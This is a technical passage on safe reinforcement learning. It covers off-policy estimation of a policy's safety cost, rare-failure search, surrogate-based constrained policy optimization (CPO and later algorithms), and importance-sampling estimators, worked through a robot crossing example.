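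Building the data-collecting policy requires a good deal of prior knowledge. Chen, Liu and Zhang learned the candidate's reward and cost value functions from 1,000 recorded episodes from 30 other policies. The evaluator therefore needs an off-policy estimate of the candidate's cost before collecting the data, and the safety guarantee is only as good as that estimate. Errors in the learned functions affect the final estimate less than the guarantee, because the evaluator knows the probabilities with which the data-collecting policy acts. The reweighting stays correct as long as that policy has not wrongly dropped an action. Chen, Liu and Zhang recommend returning to on-policy evaluation when there is very little recorded data. Their robot tests were fairly undemanding, because the method controlled only one dimension of each robot's action and left the others to the candidate.

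A data-collecting policy designed in a simulator can also lose its advantage in the real environment. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation*, changed the simulated dynamics in the way that was worst for each method. The variance of two earlier designs, neither with a safety constraint, rose more than that of on-policy evaluation. Their own method, which also has no safety constraint, trains the data-collecting policy against such worst-case changes. Under changed dynamics, it had lower variance than on-policy evaluation on randomly generated problems and an inventory task. *Behaviour Policy Optimization* (2025) uses one policy to collect low-variance data during training while the learner improves another, and reports more stable and efficient learning than with on-policy data.

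### Why this helps less when the quantity of interest is the harm

Chen, Liu and Zhang estimate reward, and cost appears only in the constraint. The robot's owner wants to estimate cost, so the most informative runs are those with collisions. For example, at one crossing where the robot is hurried, the candidate policy drives fast with probability 0.9 and collides with probability 0.018 per visit, which gives a variance of 0.0177. The owner could instead make the robot always drive fast and count each collision as 0.9. This keeps the mean the same and reduces the variance to 0.0159, so the owner needs 10 percent fewer visits to the crossing for the same precision. But each visit is 11 percent more likely to cause a collision, so the total number of collisions hardly changes.

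This holds more generally when every run costs either 0 or 1. Let K be the expected cost of a run under the data-collecting policy, and M the mean square of the reweighted cost. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

M × K ≥ J_C(π)²

When the candidate collects its own data, M and K both equal J_C(π), which meets this bound exactly. If another data-collecting policy has K no higher than J_C(π), its M must be at least J_C(π), so its variance cannot be lower than the candidate's. For costs of this kind, reweighting alone therefore cannot reduce the variance under the constraint with ε = 0. There is more room to reduce it when costs vary in size, as motor wear does, because a data-collecting policy can then incur the rare large costs more often and the frequent small ones less often.

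### Searching for rare failures

Inducing failures is much less of a problem in a simulator, where the main concern is the number of runs. Uesato and colleagues reduced that number by choosing the starting conditions of each run, such as the shape of a race track or a humanoid's initial pose. They chose them using a function f that predicts the probability of failure from a given start. The finished agent almost never failed, so they learned f from data collected earlier in training, when the agent failed more often.

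To find a single failure, the evaluator draws many possible starts and runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk. The humanoid fell after a median of 33 such runs, compared with 110,000 for random testing. The search took about 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, compared with 77 hours for random testing. A simulated racing car hit a wall after 5 runs instead of 1,000.

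A failure found in this way does not show how often failures happen. To estimate the rate, the evaluator keeps each randomly drawn start with probability √f, where f is its predicted risk of failure, and weights the result in proportion to 1/√f. A start with a predicted risk of 1 percent is 10 times as likely to be kept as one with a risk of 0.01 percent. The square root minimises the variance of the estimate because a risky start leads to failure only some of the time. To estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95 percent confidence, this method needed 15,000 episodes on the humanoid and 750 on the driving task, compared with 510,000 and 11,000 for random testing. A factor of three is far too coarse to separate a cost of 0.1458 from a limit of 0.13.

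The method assumes that weak agents fail in the same kinds of situations as the final one. The predictor must be right about which starts are riskier, but it can be wrong about how often the final agent fails. If training has removed the old failures and left a new kind, the predictor may give the new kind a low risk. The evaluator then seldom tests it, and most estimates come out too low. If a test almost never included the conditions behind half of the robot's collisions, the estimate for p = 0.9 would usually be near 0.073, well within the limit. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random tests, which at worst doubles the number of runs, and using their result if they find several failures.

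Much of the later work tries to prevent such gaps. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) deals with failures in separate regions, where a poor search wastes many samples on the harmless conditions in between. It searches in the transformed space of an invertible neural network, where the samples correspond more closely to the failure regions. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) combines several simplified distributions to keep the search workable when many variables describe a situation. It tests this method on a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* mixes some ordinary sampling into the search so that no scenario has zero probability. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification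 of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds a guarantee on the error for a finite number of samples.

The same problem appears with language models, where the rare event may be a harmful answer to a given prompt. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) samples from a distribution that makes such answers more likely and then reweights them. If that distribution gives too little probability to some of the harmful answers the original model produces, the few that are sampled get very large weights. An evaluator can therefore see many more failures than by sampling from the original model and still get a worse estimate of how common they are.

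## Surrogate functions for small policy changes

On-policy Monte Carlo needs a new batch of runs for every policy. A surrogate function estimates the costs of many new policies from a single batch collected with the current policy. It accounts for how a new policy would act in the states in that batch, but not for the different states the new policy would reach. This omission has little effect when the policy change is small, but it can make an infeasible policy appear feasible when the change is large.

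### The exact difference between two costs

Let π be the current policy and π′ a new one. Their costs differ by

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[A_C^π(s, a)], where s comes from d^π′ and a from π′

This identity averages the old policy's advantage over the states and actions that the new policy produces. Achiam and colleagues take it from a 2002 paper by Sham Kakade and John Langford.

To see why it holds, we can follow a run of π′ and compare, before each step, the future cost expected if π took over immediately with the future cost expected if π took over one step later. The second minus the first is, on average, the advantage of the action taken in between. When these differences are added up along the run, the intermediate expectations cancel, leaving the run's total cost minus the J_C(π) expected at the start.

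Without discounting, the right-hand side is the sum of the expected advantages over all steps. For the robot, π has p = 0.5 and π′ has p = 0.9. When the robot is calm, driving fast has an advantage of +0.005 and driving slow has an advantage of −0.005, so the average advantage under π′ is 0.9 × 0.005 − 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.004. When the robot is hurried, the average is 0.012. At the last crossing, it no longer matters whether the robot leaves in a hurry, so the averages fall to 0 when it is calm and 0.008 when it is hurried.

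We still need to weight these averages by how often the robot is calm or hurried. After the first crossing, it is hurried with probability 0.9 under the new policy and 0.5 under the old one.

| Source of the states | Crossing 1 | Each of crossings 2 to 9 | Crossing 10 | Sum over the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New policy | 0.004 | 0.0112 | 0.0072 | 0.1008 |
| Old policy | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.072 |

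The first row gives 0.045 + 0.1008 = 0.1458, the exact cost of p = 0.9. But an evaluator can get the new policy's states only by running it, so the identity doesn't yet remove the need for a trial.

### Replacing the new policy's states

The surrogate uses the old policy's states instead, as in the second row of the table:

surrogate cost of π′ = J_C(π) + 1/(1 − γ) × E[A_C^π(s, a)], where s comes from d^π and a from π′

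For the robot, this gives 0.045 + 0.072 = 0.117, which is under the limit of 0.13. An owner who relied on this estimate would approve a policy with a true cost of 0.1458. The error of 0.0288 comes entirely from the states, because the calculation treats the robot as hurried at half of the later crossings when it would be hurried at nine out of ten. More data would not help, because the calculation already uses the exact advantages and behaviour of the old policy.

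The actions still need a correction because the recorded ones came from π. The evaluator multiplies each recorded advantage by the importance ratio π′(a|s)/π(a|s), which is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for a fast crossing and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for a slow one. The surrogate is therefore between on-policy evaluation, which needs no correction, and full off-policy evaluation, which must also correct for the changed states. Each term in the surrogate has only one ratio, so the surrogate has much lower variance than an estimate that reweights whole trajectories.

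For the robot, the surrogate is the straight line 0.045 + 0.18(p′ − 0.5), where p′ is the new policy's probability of driving fast. This line is tangent to the true cost curve, 0.18p′², at p′ = 0.5. The error is the gap between them, 0.18(p′ − 0.5)², so doubling the policy change quadruples the error.

| New policy | Surrogate cost | True cost | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.55 | 0.0540 | 0.0545 | 0.0005 |
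| p = 0.6 | 0.0630 | 0.0648 | 0.0018 |
| p = 0.7 | 0.0810 | 0.0882 | 0.0072 |
| p = 0.9 | 0.1170 | 0.1458 | 0.0288 |
| p = 0.97 | 0.1296 | 0.1694 | 0.0398 |

Achiam and colleagues point out that, in general, the surrogate matches the true difference to first order in the policy's parameters. The sign of the error depends on the problem. The robot's surrogate is too low because driving fast leads to the state in which driving fast is dangerous. If driving fast led away from that state, the surrogate would be too high.

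Records from a cautious policy make the problem worse. If the old policy had p = 0.1, the robot would seldom be hurried in the records, and the surrogate cost of p = 0.9 would be 0.031, about a fifth of the true value. Even p = 1 would have a surrogate cost of only 0.034, so every policy would appear to meet the limit.

### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimization (CPO) to change the policy only as far as the surrogate can be trusted. In each iteration, the algorithm runs the current policy π_k, estimates the advantages for reward and cost, and looks for the policy π that solves

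maximise E[A^π_k(s, a)]

subject to J_C(π_k) + 1/(1 − γ) × E[A_C^π_k(s, a)] ≤ d

and D_KL(π‖π_k) ≤ δ

In both expectations, the states come from π_k and the actions from π. The objective is a surrogate for return, and the first constraint uses a surrogate for cost. The second constraint limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In a single state it is Σ_a π(a|s) log(π(a|s)/π_k(a|s)), and CPO averages it over the states that π_k visits. The policies whose average divergence from π_k is within δ form the trust region. With δ = 0.01, the value used in the 2017 experiments, the robot could go from p = 0.5 to about p = 0.57 in one update. Going from p = 0.5 to p = 0.9 would give a divergence of 0.37, which is 37 times the limit.

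This problem is still too hard to solve exactly for a neural network with thousands of parameters. CPO therefore approximates it near the current parameters θ_k:

maximise gᵀ(θ − θ_k)

subject to c + bᵀ(θ − θ_k) ≤ 0

and ½(θ − θ_k)ᵀH(θ − θ_k) ≤ δ

Here g and b are the gradients of the two surrogates, c = J_C(π_k) − d is the current violation, and the matrix H describes how quickly the divergence grows in each direction. If some policy satisfies both constraints, the solution moves the parameters in the direction H⁻¹(g − λb). The weight λ plays the same role as in the Lagrangian form, but CPO recalculates it at each update, so it can't lag behind changes in the cost. For a single cost constraint, the solution has a closed form. Inverting H would take too much computation, so CPO approximates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b iteratively with the conjugate gradient method. Finally, it shortens the step until the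 surrogate cost estimated from the batch is within the limit.

Suppose the robot's trainer starts CPO at p = 0.5 with perfect estimates. The first five updates go to the edge of the trust region and bring p to 0.57, 0.64, 0.71, 0.77 and 0.83. The cost constraint stops the sixth update before it reaches the edge, at p = 0.850, where the true cost is 0.13006, only 0.00006 over the limit. By comparison, a single jump to p = 0.9 makes the surrogate wrong by 0.0288.

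The small steps work only because each new policy runs and provides new data, so they don't help an owner who has to evaluate the policy with p = 0.9 from existing records of the policy with p = 0.5.

With real data, sampling error soon exceeds the surrogate's error. In the first update the surrogate is wrong by 0.0009, but an estimate of the cost of p = 0.5 from 100 runs has a standard error of 0.021. The trainer would need about 56,000 runs to bring the standard error down to 0.0009.

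If the current policy is over the limit, c is positive and the ordinary update pulls the cost back down, provided the trust region contains a policy that satisfies the approximated constraint. Otherwise CPO takes the recovery step

θ = θ_k − √(2δ/(bᵀH⁻¹b)) × H⁻¹b

which ignores reward and goes as far as the trust region allows in the direction that reduces cost. From p = 0.9, the robot would need to slow down to about p = 0.851 to meet the approximated constraint, but the trust region ends at p = 0.858. A recovery step takes it there, at a cost of 0.1324, and the next ordinary update brings it to p = 0.850. The robot therefore runs two infeasible policies on the way back.

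### The worst-case bound

Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how far a policy from the exact update, before the approximations for neural networks, can exceed the cost limit:

J_C(π_k+1) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γε/(1 − γ)²

ε is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, in absolute value: max_s |E[A_C^π_k(s, a)]| with a from π_k+1.

The surrogate's error comes only from using the state distribution of π instead of π′, so it is at most ε/(1 − γ) times the total difference between the two distributions, Σ_s |d^π′(s) − d^π(s)|. That difference is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average total variation distance between the policies' action probabilities. Within the trust region, this average is at most √(δ/2). Multiplying the three factors gives the bound. Earlier results of this kind used the largest difference between the policies in any state. The bound of Achiam and colleagues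 uses the average, which is closer to what trust-region algorithms control.

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times ε. With γ = 0.995, the value in the paper's experiments, it is about 5,600 times ε, so an ε of 0.04 would permit an excess of 225. In one of the tasks, each step in an unsafe area had a cost of 1, so no policy could have a discounted cost above 1/(1 − 0.995) = 200. The bound would therefore not rule out any policy in that task, even though the update adds at most 0.04 to the expected cost in any single state.

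The bound is loose because the proof covers the worst case, in which every changed action puts the agent in different states for the rest of the run and those states have the largest advantage. The robot's choice affects its state for only one crossing. Applied to all ten crossings without discounting, the same steps give an error bound of 0.43 for p = 0.9, which is 15 times the actual error. Achiam and colleagues call their bounds tight, but only in the sense that both sides are zero when the two policies are the same.

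Smaller steps tighten the bound more than the factor √(2δ) alone would, because ε also shrinks towards zero as the new policy approaches the old one. The bound therefore falls roughly in proportion to δ. It grows without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1, so it can't cover a constraint on the long-run average cost per step, which involves no discounting. A bound for that case would need to account for how quickly the effects of an action fade.

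Achiam and colleagues prove that if each update adds the bound's error term to the surrogate cost and keeps the sum within the limit, every policy will be feasible, provided the first one is and the advantages are exact. Their method, CPO, does not use this update because for discount factors close to 1 the error term is so large that the policy would hardly move. CPO takes larger steps instead, without the guarantee.

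### The experiments of 2017

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running around a wide circle but must stay inside a narrower strip, and each step outside the strip adds 1 to the cost. In Gather, it earns reward for collecting apples and must avoid bombs, each of which adds 1 to the cost. They used a point mass and a four-legged "ant" in both tasks, and a humanoid only in Circle. They averaged results over 5 training runs for the point mass and 10 for the others.

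"Constrained Policy Optimization" compares its algorithm, CPO, with a Lagrangian method that adjusts λ gradually, using the same trust region for both. CPO kept the cost approximately within the limit in all five environments, and almost exactly at the limit for the point mass. The Lagrangian method usually ended within the limit, but its cost was less steady during training. An unconstrained algorithm exceeded the limit in all five environments, so the constraint made a difference.

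A fixed penalty weight was again hard to choose. On the ant's Circle task, a weight of 1 led to very high costs, and with a weight of 5 the ant never learned to earn any reward.

In four of the five environments, the cost in this comparison was the true cost plus a learned prediction of the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 to 20 steps. CPO constrained this deliberately higher figure. This "cost shaping" provides a safety margin and signals a likely violation before it happens. When Achiam and colleagues measured the true cost on the two ant tasks, shaping compensated for almost all of CPO's approximation errors. Without shaping, CPO came close to meeting the limit but did not fully meet it.

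Some errors came from the advantage estimates. For the ant and the humanoid, CPO had to give less weight to costs far in the future when it estimated the cost advantages. Otherwise it greatly overestimated how strongly the cost depended on the policy's parameters and took unsafe steps. There was also little data near the limit in the ant's Gather task, where the limit was 0.2 bombs per episode and a batch contained about 200 episodes. If bombs were independent events, the estimated cost would have a standard error of about 0.03, or 15 percent of the limit.

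### What later algorithms changed

*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) attributes CPO's violations to sampling error, the approximation of the update problem, and the conjugate gradient method. Its algorithm, FOCOPS, removes the last two. It first solves the update problem over all possible policies, not only those that the neural network can represent. The solution has a simple form that makes actions with a high reward advantage more likely and those with a high cost advantage less likely. FOCOPS then trains the network to match this policy by ordinary gradient descent, ignoring states in which the network has already moved too far from the old policy.

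FOCOPS keeps the substitution of states and the worst-case bound. In theory, its adjustment of λ depends on the new policy's cost, but in practice it uses only the current policy's cost, on the assumption that the two are close. If the robot were at p = 0.83, with a cost of 0.125, λ would fall even if the next policy would exceed the limit.

The 2020 tests limited the speed of six simulated robots to half of what an unconstrained agent reached. FOCOPS earned more reward than CPO and two Lagrangian methods on most of the robots while enforcing the limit. One of the Lagrangian methods earned more on the half-cheetah but exceeded the limit by nearly 9 percent.

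In each update, the constrained update projection algorithm (CUP) of Yang and colleagues first improves the return without regard to the constraint, then projects the result back to a policy whose surrogate cost is within the limit. Both steps use only gradients. CPO's theory assumes exact advantages, but most implementations use generalized advantage estimation, which adds up a critic's prediction errors over the following steps and shrinks their weights by a factor κ at each step. A smaller κ reduces the variance but adds bias. Yang and colleagues extend the surrogate and its bound to these estimates.

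CPO's bound is the special case κ = 0. For larger κ, the general bound with total variation distance contains the number of states as a factor, so it isn't useful for a robot whose position and speed vary continuously. The extension justifies the form of the surrogate already in use, but it doesn't provide a usable safety margin.

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, deal with what happens after a violation. Their algorithm keeps the gradual adjustment of λ but adds an immediate correction whenever the surrogate cost is above the limit. If g(θ) is the excess and ∇g its gradient, the smallest change of parameters that would remove it, to first order, has the length g(θ)/‖∇g‖. At p = 0.9, the robot's excess is 0.0158 and the slope of its cost is 0.324, so the change is 0.049, which leads to p = 0.851. CSPO aims for a fraction α of this change by using the weight

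λ + α × g(θ)/‖∇g‖²

in place of λ. The correction disappears once the policy is within the limit, so it doesn't change which policies solve the constrained problem. Its strength depends on the units of reward. With a reward of 1 per fast crossing and α = 0.3, it would add only about 0.05 to the robot's λ of about 33, which would hardly affect the policy.

CSPO also replaces the trust region's formal constraint with clipping. It counts an increase in surrogate cost in full, but counts a decrease only until the importance ratio has changed by 20 percent. This makes the surrogate's cost estimate more pessimistic for large policy changes. Clipping doesn't correct for differences in the states the new policy visits, because the samples still come from the old policy.

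### How the algorithms compared in 2026

Belouadah and colleagues ran CSPO and eleven other algorithms on nine simulated tasks, five in locomotion and four in navigation, with a cost limit of 25. Each algorithm had 10 million training steps and five training runs per task. The table below shows end-of-training results for seven of the tasks. PPO-Lag is a Lagrangian method that uses a clipped surrogate for reward.

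| Task | CPO return | CPO cost | PPO-Lag return | PPO-Lag cost | CSPO return | CSPO cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,056 | 19.6 | 3,134 | 24.3 | 3,232 | 24.5 |
| Humanoid | 6,213 | 18.3 | 6,415 | 25.5 | 6,497 | 18.0 |
| Hopper | 1,639 | 28.1 | 607 | 22.6 | 1,692 | 7.1 |
| CarButton | 0.85 | 33.3 | 0.52 | 25.8 | 0.70 | 23.4 |
| CarGoal | 26.7 | 27.4 | 27.7 | 26.8 | 27.1 | 24.0 |
| PointButton | 7.0 | 25.0 | 9.1 | 24.1 | 10.2 | 24.4 |
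| PointGoal | 22.6 | 26.9 | 21.8 | 22.0 | 23.8 | 23.7 |

CPO ended 8 to 33 percent above the limit on four of these tasks, although on Hopper the uncertainty is large enough that its true average may be within the limit. These results are less favourable than those from 2017 and those of Tetteh and Fleming, whose CPO policies met the limit on average.

The surrogate's error from ignoring changes in which states the policy visits is probably not the main cause of the persistent violation. Policies usually change less towards the end of training, and CPO measures the current policy's cost in every batch, so a persistent violation suggests that the updates are failing to reduce the cost. Noisy gradients are a plausible reason, because each batch had 20,000 steps, compared with 50,000 or 100,000 in 2017. But the comparison doesn't separate the possible causes.

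The first-order successors were not reliably safer. FOCOPS had costs of about 31 on both CarGoal and PointGoal, and CUP had a cost of 30.1 on PointButton. C-TRPO, an algorithm from 2025, may be the most telling case. It reshapes the trust region so that it should contain only safe policies, and it approximates the cost to first order to determine which policies are safe. Its final costs were still 34.8 on CarButton, 28.3 on CarGoal and 28.9 on PointButton.

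CSPO was within the cost limit on all nine tasks. Its developers ran the comparison and set α separately for locomotion and navigation, so an independent test might show a smaller advantage. On the half-cheetah, however, FOCOPS had a higher return than CSPO (2,871 versus 2,008), at a higher cost (20.3 versus 15.5).

A policy that meets the cost limit at the end of training may have violated it many times during training. On PointGoal, Belouadah and colleagues counted an average of 66 violations for CSPO, 112 for PPO-Lag and 215 for FOCOPS. After a violation began, CSPO took about 3 epochs of 20,000 steps each to return to the limit, compared with 7 for PPO-Lag and 21 for FOCOPS. CSPO recovered faster than all five other algorithms on six of the nine tasks, and an augmented Lagrangian method recovered faster than CSPO on the other three. CSPO's fastest recovery, on Hopper, still took more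 than two epochs, so a robot learning in the real world at that rate would take over 40,000 steps under policies that exceed the limit.

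## Reweighting recorded trajectories

A surrogate function is wrong for large policy changes because it uses the states visited by the behaviour policy. Importance sampling avoids this error by weighting whole trajectories instead of single actions. Each trajectory's weight is its probability under the candidate policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. The estimate is correct on average however much the two policies differ, but its variance can be very large.

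### Why the unknown dynamics cancel

Let μ be the behaviour policy and π the candidate. The probability that π produces a trajectory τ of H steps is a product with two kinds of factors:

P_π(τ) = P(s_0) × π(a_0|s_0) × P(c_0, s_1|s_0, a_0) × π(a_1|s_1) × P(c_1, s_2|s_1, a_1) × …

The factors with P describe the environment, and the evaluator doesn't know them. But P_μ(τ) contains exactly the same ones, so they cancel when we divide:

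w(τ) = P_π(τ)/P_μ(τ) = ρ_0 × ρ_1 × … × ρ_{H−1}, where ρ_t = π(a_t|s_t)/μ(a_t|s_t)

The weight w(τ) is the product of the importance ratios along the trajectory. If C(τ) is the trajectory's total cost, the average of w(τ)C(τ) over the behaviour policy's trajectories is

E_μ[w(τ)C(τ)] = Σ_τ P_μ(τ) × (P_π(τ)/P_μ(τ)) × C(τ) = Σ_τ P_π(τ)C(τ) = J_C(π)

The robot's owner therefore needs only the records and the two policies' action probabilities. The ratios are again 1.8 for a fast crossing and 0.2 for a slow one. A run with seven fast crossings and three slow ones has a weight of 1.8⁷ × 0.2³ = 0.49, so a collision in that run counts as about half a collision. A run with ten fast crossings has a weight of 357.

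*Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (2026) notes that the probability of stopping cancels too, so the method also works for episodes of random length. Jiang and Xie (2025) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that the method can also work when the recorded states are incomplete. For example, the owner doesn't need to know the weather on each run, as long as the old policy did not depend on it.

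### Which actions the records must contain

The derivation divides by μ(a|s), so the behaviour policy must sometimes take every action that the candidate might take in the same state. This is the support condition:

if π(a|s) > 0, then μ(a|s) > 0

Suppose a supervisor had always slowed the robot down after a fast crossing. The records would contain no fast driving while hurried and no collisions, and the estimate for p = 0.9 would be 0, however many runs the owner had. The owner can detect this problem from the weights. Their expected value is 1 when the support condition holds, because the candidate's probabilities add up to 1 over all trajectories. With this supervisor, their expected value would be 0.00006, the probability that the candidate never drives fast at two crossings in a row.

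An evaluator can relax the support condition for actions that are certain to contribute nothing, as Chen and colleagues do for their data-collecting policies. But the evaluator can't tell whether an action is harmless from records that lack it.

A deterministic behaviour policy usually fails the condition because it takes only one action in each state. Jiang and Xie note that operators of systems with one decision per user often add a little random exploration so that their records are useful for importance sampling. For a robot, random exploration could cause collisions.

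### Three ways to apply the weights

The trajectory-wise estimator averages the weighted total costs of n recorded trajectories:

Ĵ_C(π) = (1/n) Σ_i w_i C_i

The step-wise estimator weights each cost only by the ratios up to the step where it occurs:

Ĵ_C(π) = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_t γ^t × (ρ_0 × … × ρ_t) × c_t

A collision at crossing 3 doesn't depend on how the robot drives at crossings 4 to 10. The product of the ratios for those seven later crossings has an expected value of 1, so leaving it out preserves the mean and usually removes noise. Both estimators are unbiased if the action probabilities are known and the support condition holds.

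The weighted estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

Ĵ_C(π) = Σ_i w_i C_i / Σ_i w_i

The weighted estimator also has a step-wise version, which divides by the average weight at each step. Jiang and Li describe this version as the most practical estimator of the three kinds. The weighted estimate can never exceed the largest cost in the records. By contrast, a single all-fast run with one collision among 100 recorded runs adds 3.57 to the trajectory-wise estimate, although the robot rarely has more than one collision per run.

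The weighted estimator is biased, though the bias disappears as n grows. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate is that trajectory's cost, which averages 0.045 under the old policy. Small samples therefore pull the estimate towards the old policy's cost. This is dangerous when the candidate is riskier than the old policy, because the estimate then tends to be too low.

The table shows how accurate each estimator would be with 1,000 recorded runs of the robot at p = 0.5. The figure for the weighted estimator comes from a large-sample approximation.

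| Estimator | Unbiased | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory-wise | Yes | 0.169 |
| Step-wise | Yes | 0.085 |
| Weighted, trajectory-wise | No | 0.156 |

The true cost is 0.1458, so the smallest standard error is more than half the true cost and the largest exceeds it. Running the candidate 1,000 times would give a standard error of 0.012. To separate the candidate's cost from the limit by two standard errors, the owner would need about 117,000 recorded runs with the step-wise estimator, 460,000 with the trajectory-wise estimator, or 2,300 runs of the candidate itself.

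Dividing by the sum of the weights helps little here because collisions are rare. It works best when every run has about the same cost, since errors in the weights then cancel. Each of the robot's runs has a cost of 0 or 1, and neither value is close to the average relative to the average's size.

Leaving out later ratios usually reduces variance, but not always. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2020) gives a two-step problem in which the step-wise estimator has a variance of 0.245 and the trajectory-wise estimator 0.12. The step-wise estimator reduces the variance of each term but can increase the covariance between terms of the same trajectory. Liu and colleagues prove that its variance is no higher than the trajectory-wise estimator's when trajectories with large weights also tend to have large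 weighted outcomes.

### How the variance grows with the horizon

The variance depends mainly on the mean square of the weights. For one crossing, this is

E_μ[ρ²] = 0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64

The robot's choices at different crossings are independent, so the mean squares multiply. Over 10 crossings their product is 1.64¹⁰ ≈ 141, and over 50 crossings it is about 5.5 × 10¹⁰.

The effective sample size is the number of recorded trajectories divided by this mean square. It is roughly the number of runs of the candidate that would be equally informative. The owner's 1,000 records are as informative as about 7 runs. For the trajectory-wise estimate of collisions, they are as informative as only 5, because the runs with the largest weights also have the most collisions.

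The effective sample size depends strongly on how far the candidate's p is from 0.5. The table gives the effective sample size of 1,000 recorded trajectories for routes of two lengths.

| Candidate | Mean square per step | Effective size, 10 crossings | Effective size, 50 crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.55 | 1.01 | 905 | 608 |
| p = 0.6 | 1.04 | 676 | 141 |
| p = 0.7 | 1.16 | 227 | 0.6 |
| p = 0.8 | 1.36 | 46 | 0.0002 |
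| p = 0.9 | 1.64 | 7 | 0.00000002 |

Records from a more cautious policy would be even less useful. If the old policy had p = 0.1, each fast crossing would have a ratio of 9, and the mean square weight over 10 crossings would be about 1.2 billion.

When actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, a single step can make the estimate useless. *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* notes that the variance of the weights can be infinite even for policies that draw actions from normal distributions. This happens, for example, when the candidate's distribution has at least twice the variance of the behaviour policy's.

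As the route gets longer, nearly all weights shrink towards zero. The robot's fast and slow crossings are equally common in the records, so each crossing multiplies the typical weight by √(1.8 × 0.2) = 0.6, and after 10 crossings it is 0.006. Liu and colleagues prove that, in general, the weight of almost every trajectory falls exponentially at a rate given by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies. The mean weight stays at 1 because a few rare trajectories have huge weights. For the robot, runs with only fast crossings make up one in 1,024 of the records but contribute 88 percent of the mean square weight.

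This makes the problem hard to detect from the records. Evaluators usually estimate the effective sample size from the observed weights as (Σw)²/Σw². About 38 percent of data sets with 1,000 runs contain no all-fast run. In these, the formula gives an effective size of about 26 instead of 7, because the largest weights are missing.

Rawat (2026) shows the same effect in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, using a simulated programme of home visits to families. The exact variance of the weights rose from 2.8 at 4 steps to 73,000 at 32 steps and 5.8 billion at 64. When Rawat estimated the variance from 100,000 simulated episodes, the estimate was lower at 64 steps than at 32, although the true variance cannot fall as the number of steps grows.

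Reweighting can reduce variance only if the behaviour policy suits the purpose. *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search* (2017) shows that if the environment is deterministic and all returns are positive, there is a behaviour policy that reduces the variance to zero. However, an evaluator working with existing records can no longer choose the behaviour policy.

### What this means for rare costs

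An unbiased estimator can be too low most of the time if it is occasionally far too high. The candidate drives fast at all ten crossings in 35 percent of its runs, and these runs account for 43 percent of its collisions. But 1,000 records from p = 0.5 have only about a 15 percent chance of containing an all-fast run with a collision. One such run adds 0.357 to the trajectory-wise estimate, more than twice the candidate's true cost. Without one, the estimate omits 43 percent of that cost on average.

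As a result, the estimate falls below the limit of 0.13 in about three out of four data sets of this size, and the owner would accept an infeasible policy. With 1,000 runs of the candidate, this would happen about 9 percent of the time. The same skew is less dangerous when the evaluator estimates a non-negative reward, because an estimate that is too low leads the owner to reject a good policy.

If the records contain no cost, every estimator described so far gives 0, whatever the weights are. With 50 recorded runs of the robot, the probability of this is about 11 percent. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 6 percent on the collision rate of the recorded policy, which has p = 0.5. That bound doesn't apply to the candidate, which drives fast while hurried 3.24 times as often.

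### Adding a learned prediction

Jiang and Li's doubly robust estimator combines importance sampling with a cost critic. The critic predicts the policy's cost, and the reweighted records correct for the critic's errors.

Take a problem with a single decision. The critic Q̂_C(s, a) predicts the cost of each action, and averaging its predictions over the candidate's actions gives V̂_C(s). The estimate from one record is

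V̂_C(s) + ρ × (c − Q̂_C(s, a))

Under the behaviour policy, the average of ρQ̂_C(s, a) is V̂_C(s), so these two terms cancel on average and leave ρc, the ordinary importance sampling estimate. The critic therefore causes no bias, even if it is completely wrong. If it is accurate, c − Q̂_C is usually smaller than c, so the ratio multiplies a smaller number.

To extend this to several steps, Jiang and Li rewrite the step-wise estimator as a recursion that starts at the end of the trajectory:

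V_t = ρ_t × (c_t + γV_{t+1})

Each step is now a one-decision problem whose outcome is the current cost plus the estimate for the rest of the trajectory. Applying the same correction at each step gives

V_t = V̂_C(s_t) + ρ_t × (c_t + γV_{t+1} − Q̂_C(s_t, a_t))

with V_H = 0. The policy's estimated cost is the average of V_0 over the recorded trajectories.

When the robot is hurried on its last crossing, a perfect critic predicts a cost of 0.02 for driving fast and 0 for driving slow, so V̂_C = 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. A recorded slow crossing gives an estimate of 0.018. A fast crossing without a collision gives 0.018 + 1.8 × (0 − 0.02) = −0.018, and one with a collision gives 0.018 + 1.8 × (1 − 0.02) = 1.782. Weighted by how often each occurs in the records, these estimates average 0.018, which is the correct value.

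The critic must be fit on different records from those it helps to correct, because otherwise its errors would be related to theirs. Jiang and Li split the data, fit the critic on one part and apply the correction to the other. They then swap the parts and average the two results, so that every record is used.

Jiang and Li's variance theorem separates the randomness at each step into the choice of action, the cost and the next state. A good critic removes the variance due to the choice of action, but not the variance due to chance in the environment, which the squared ratios still multiply. Jiang and Li also show that, without further assumptions about the environment, no unbiased estimator can avoid the variance due to the environment.

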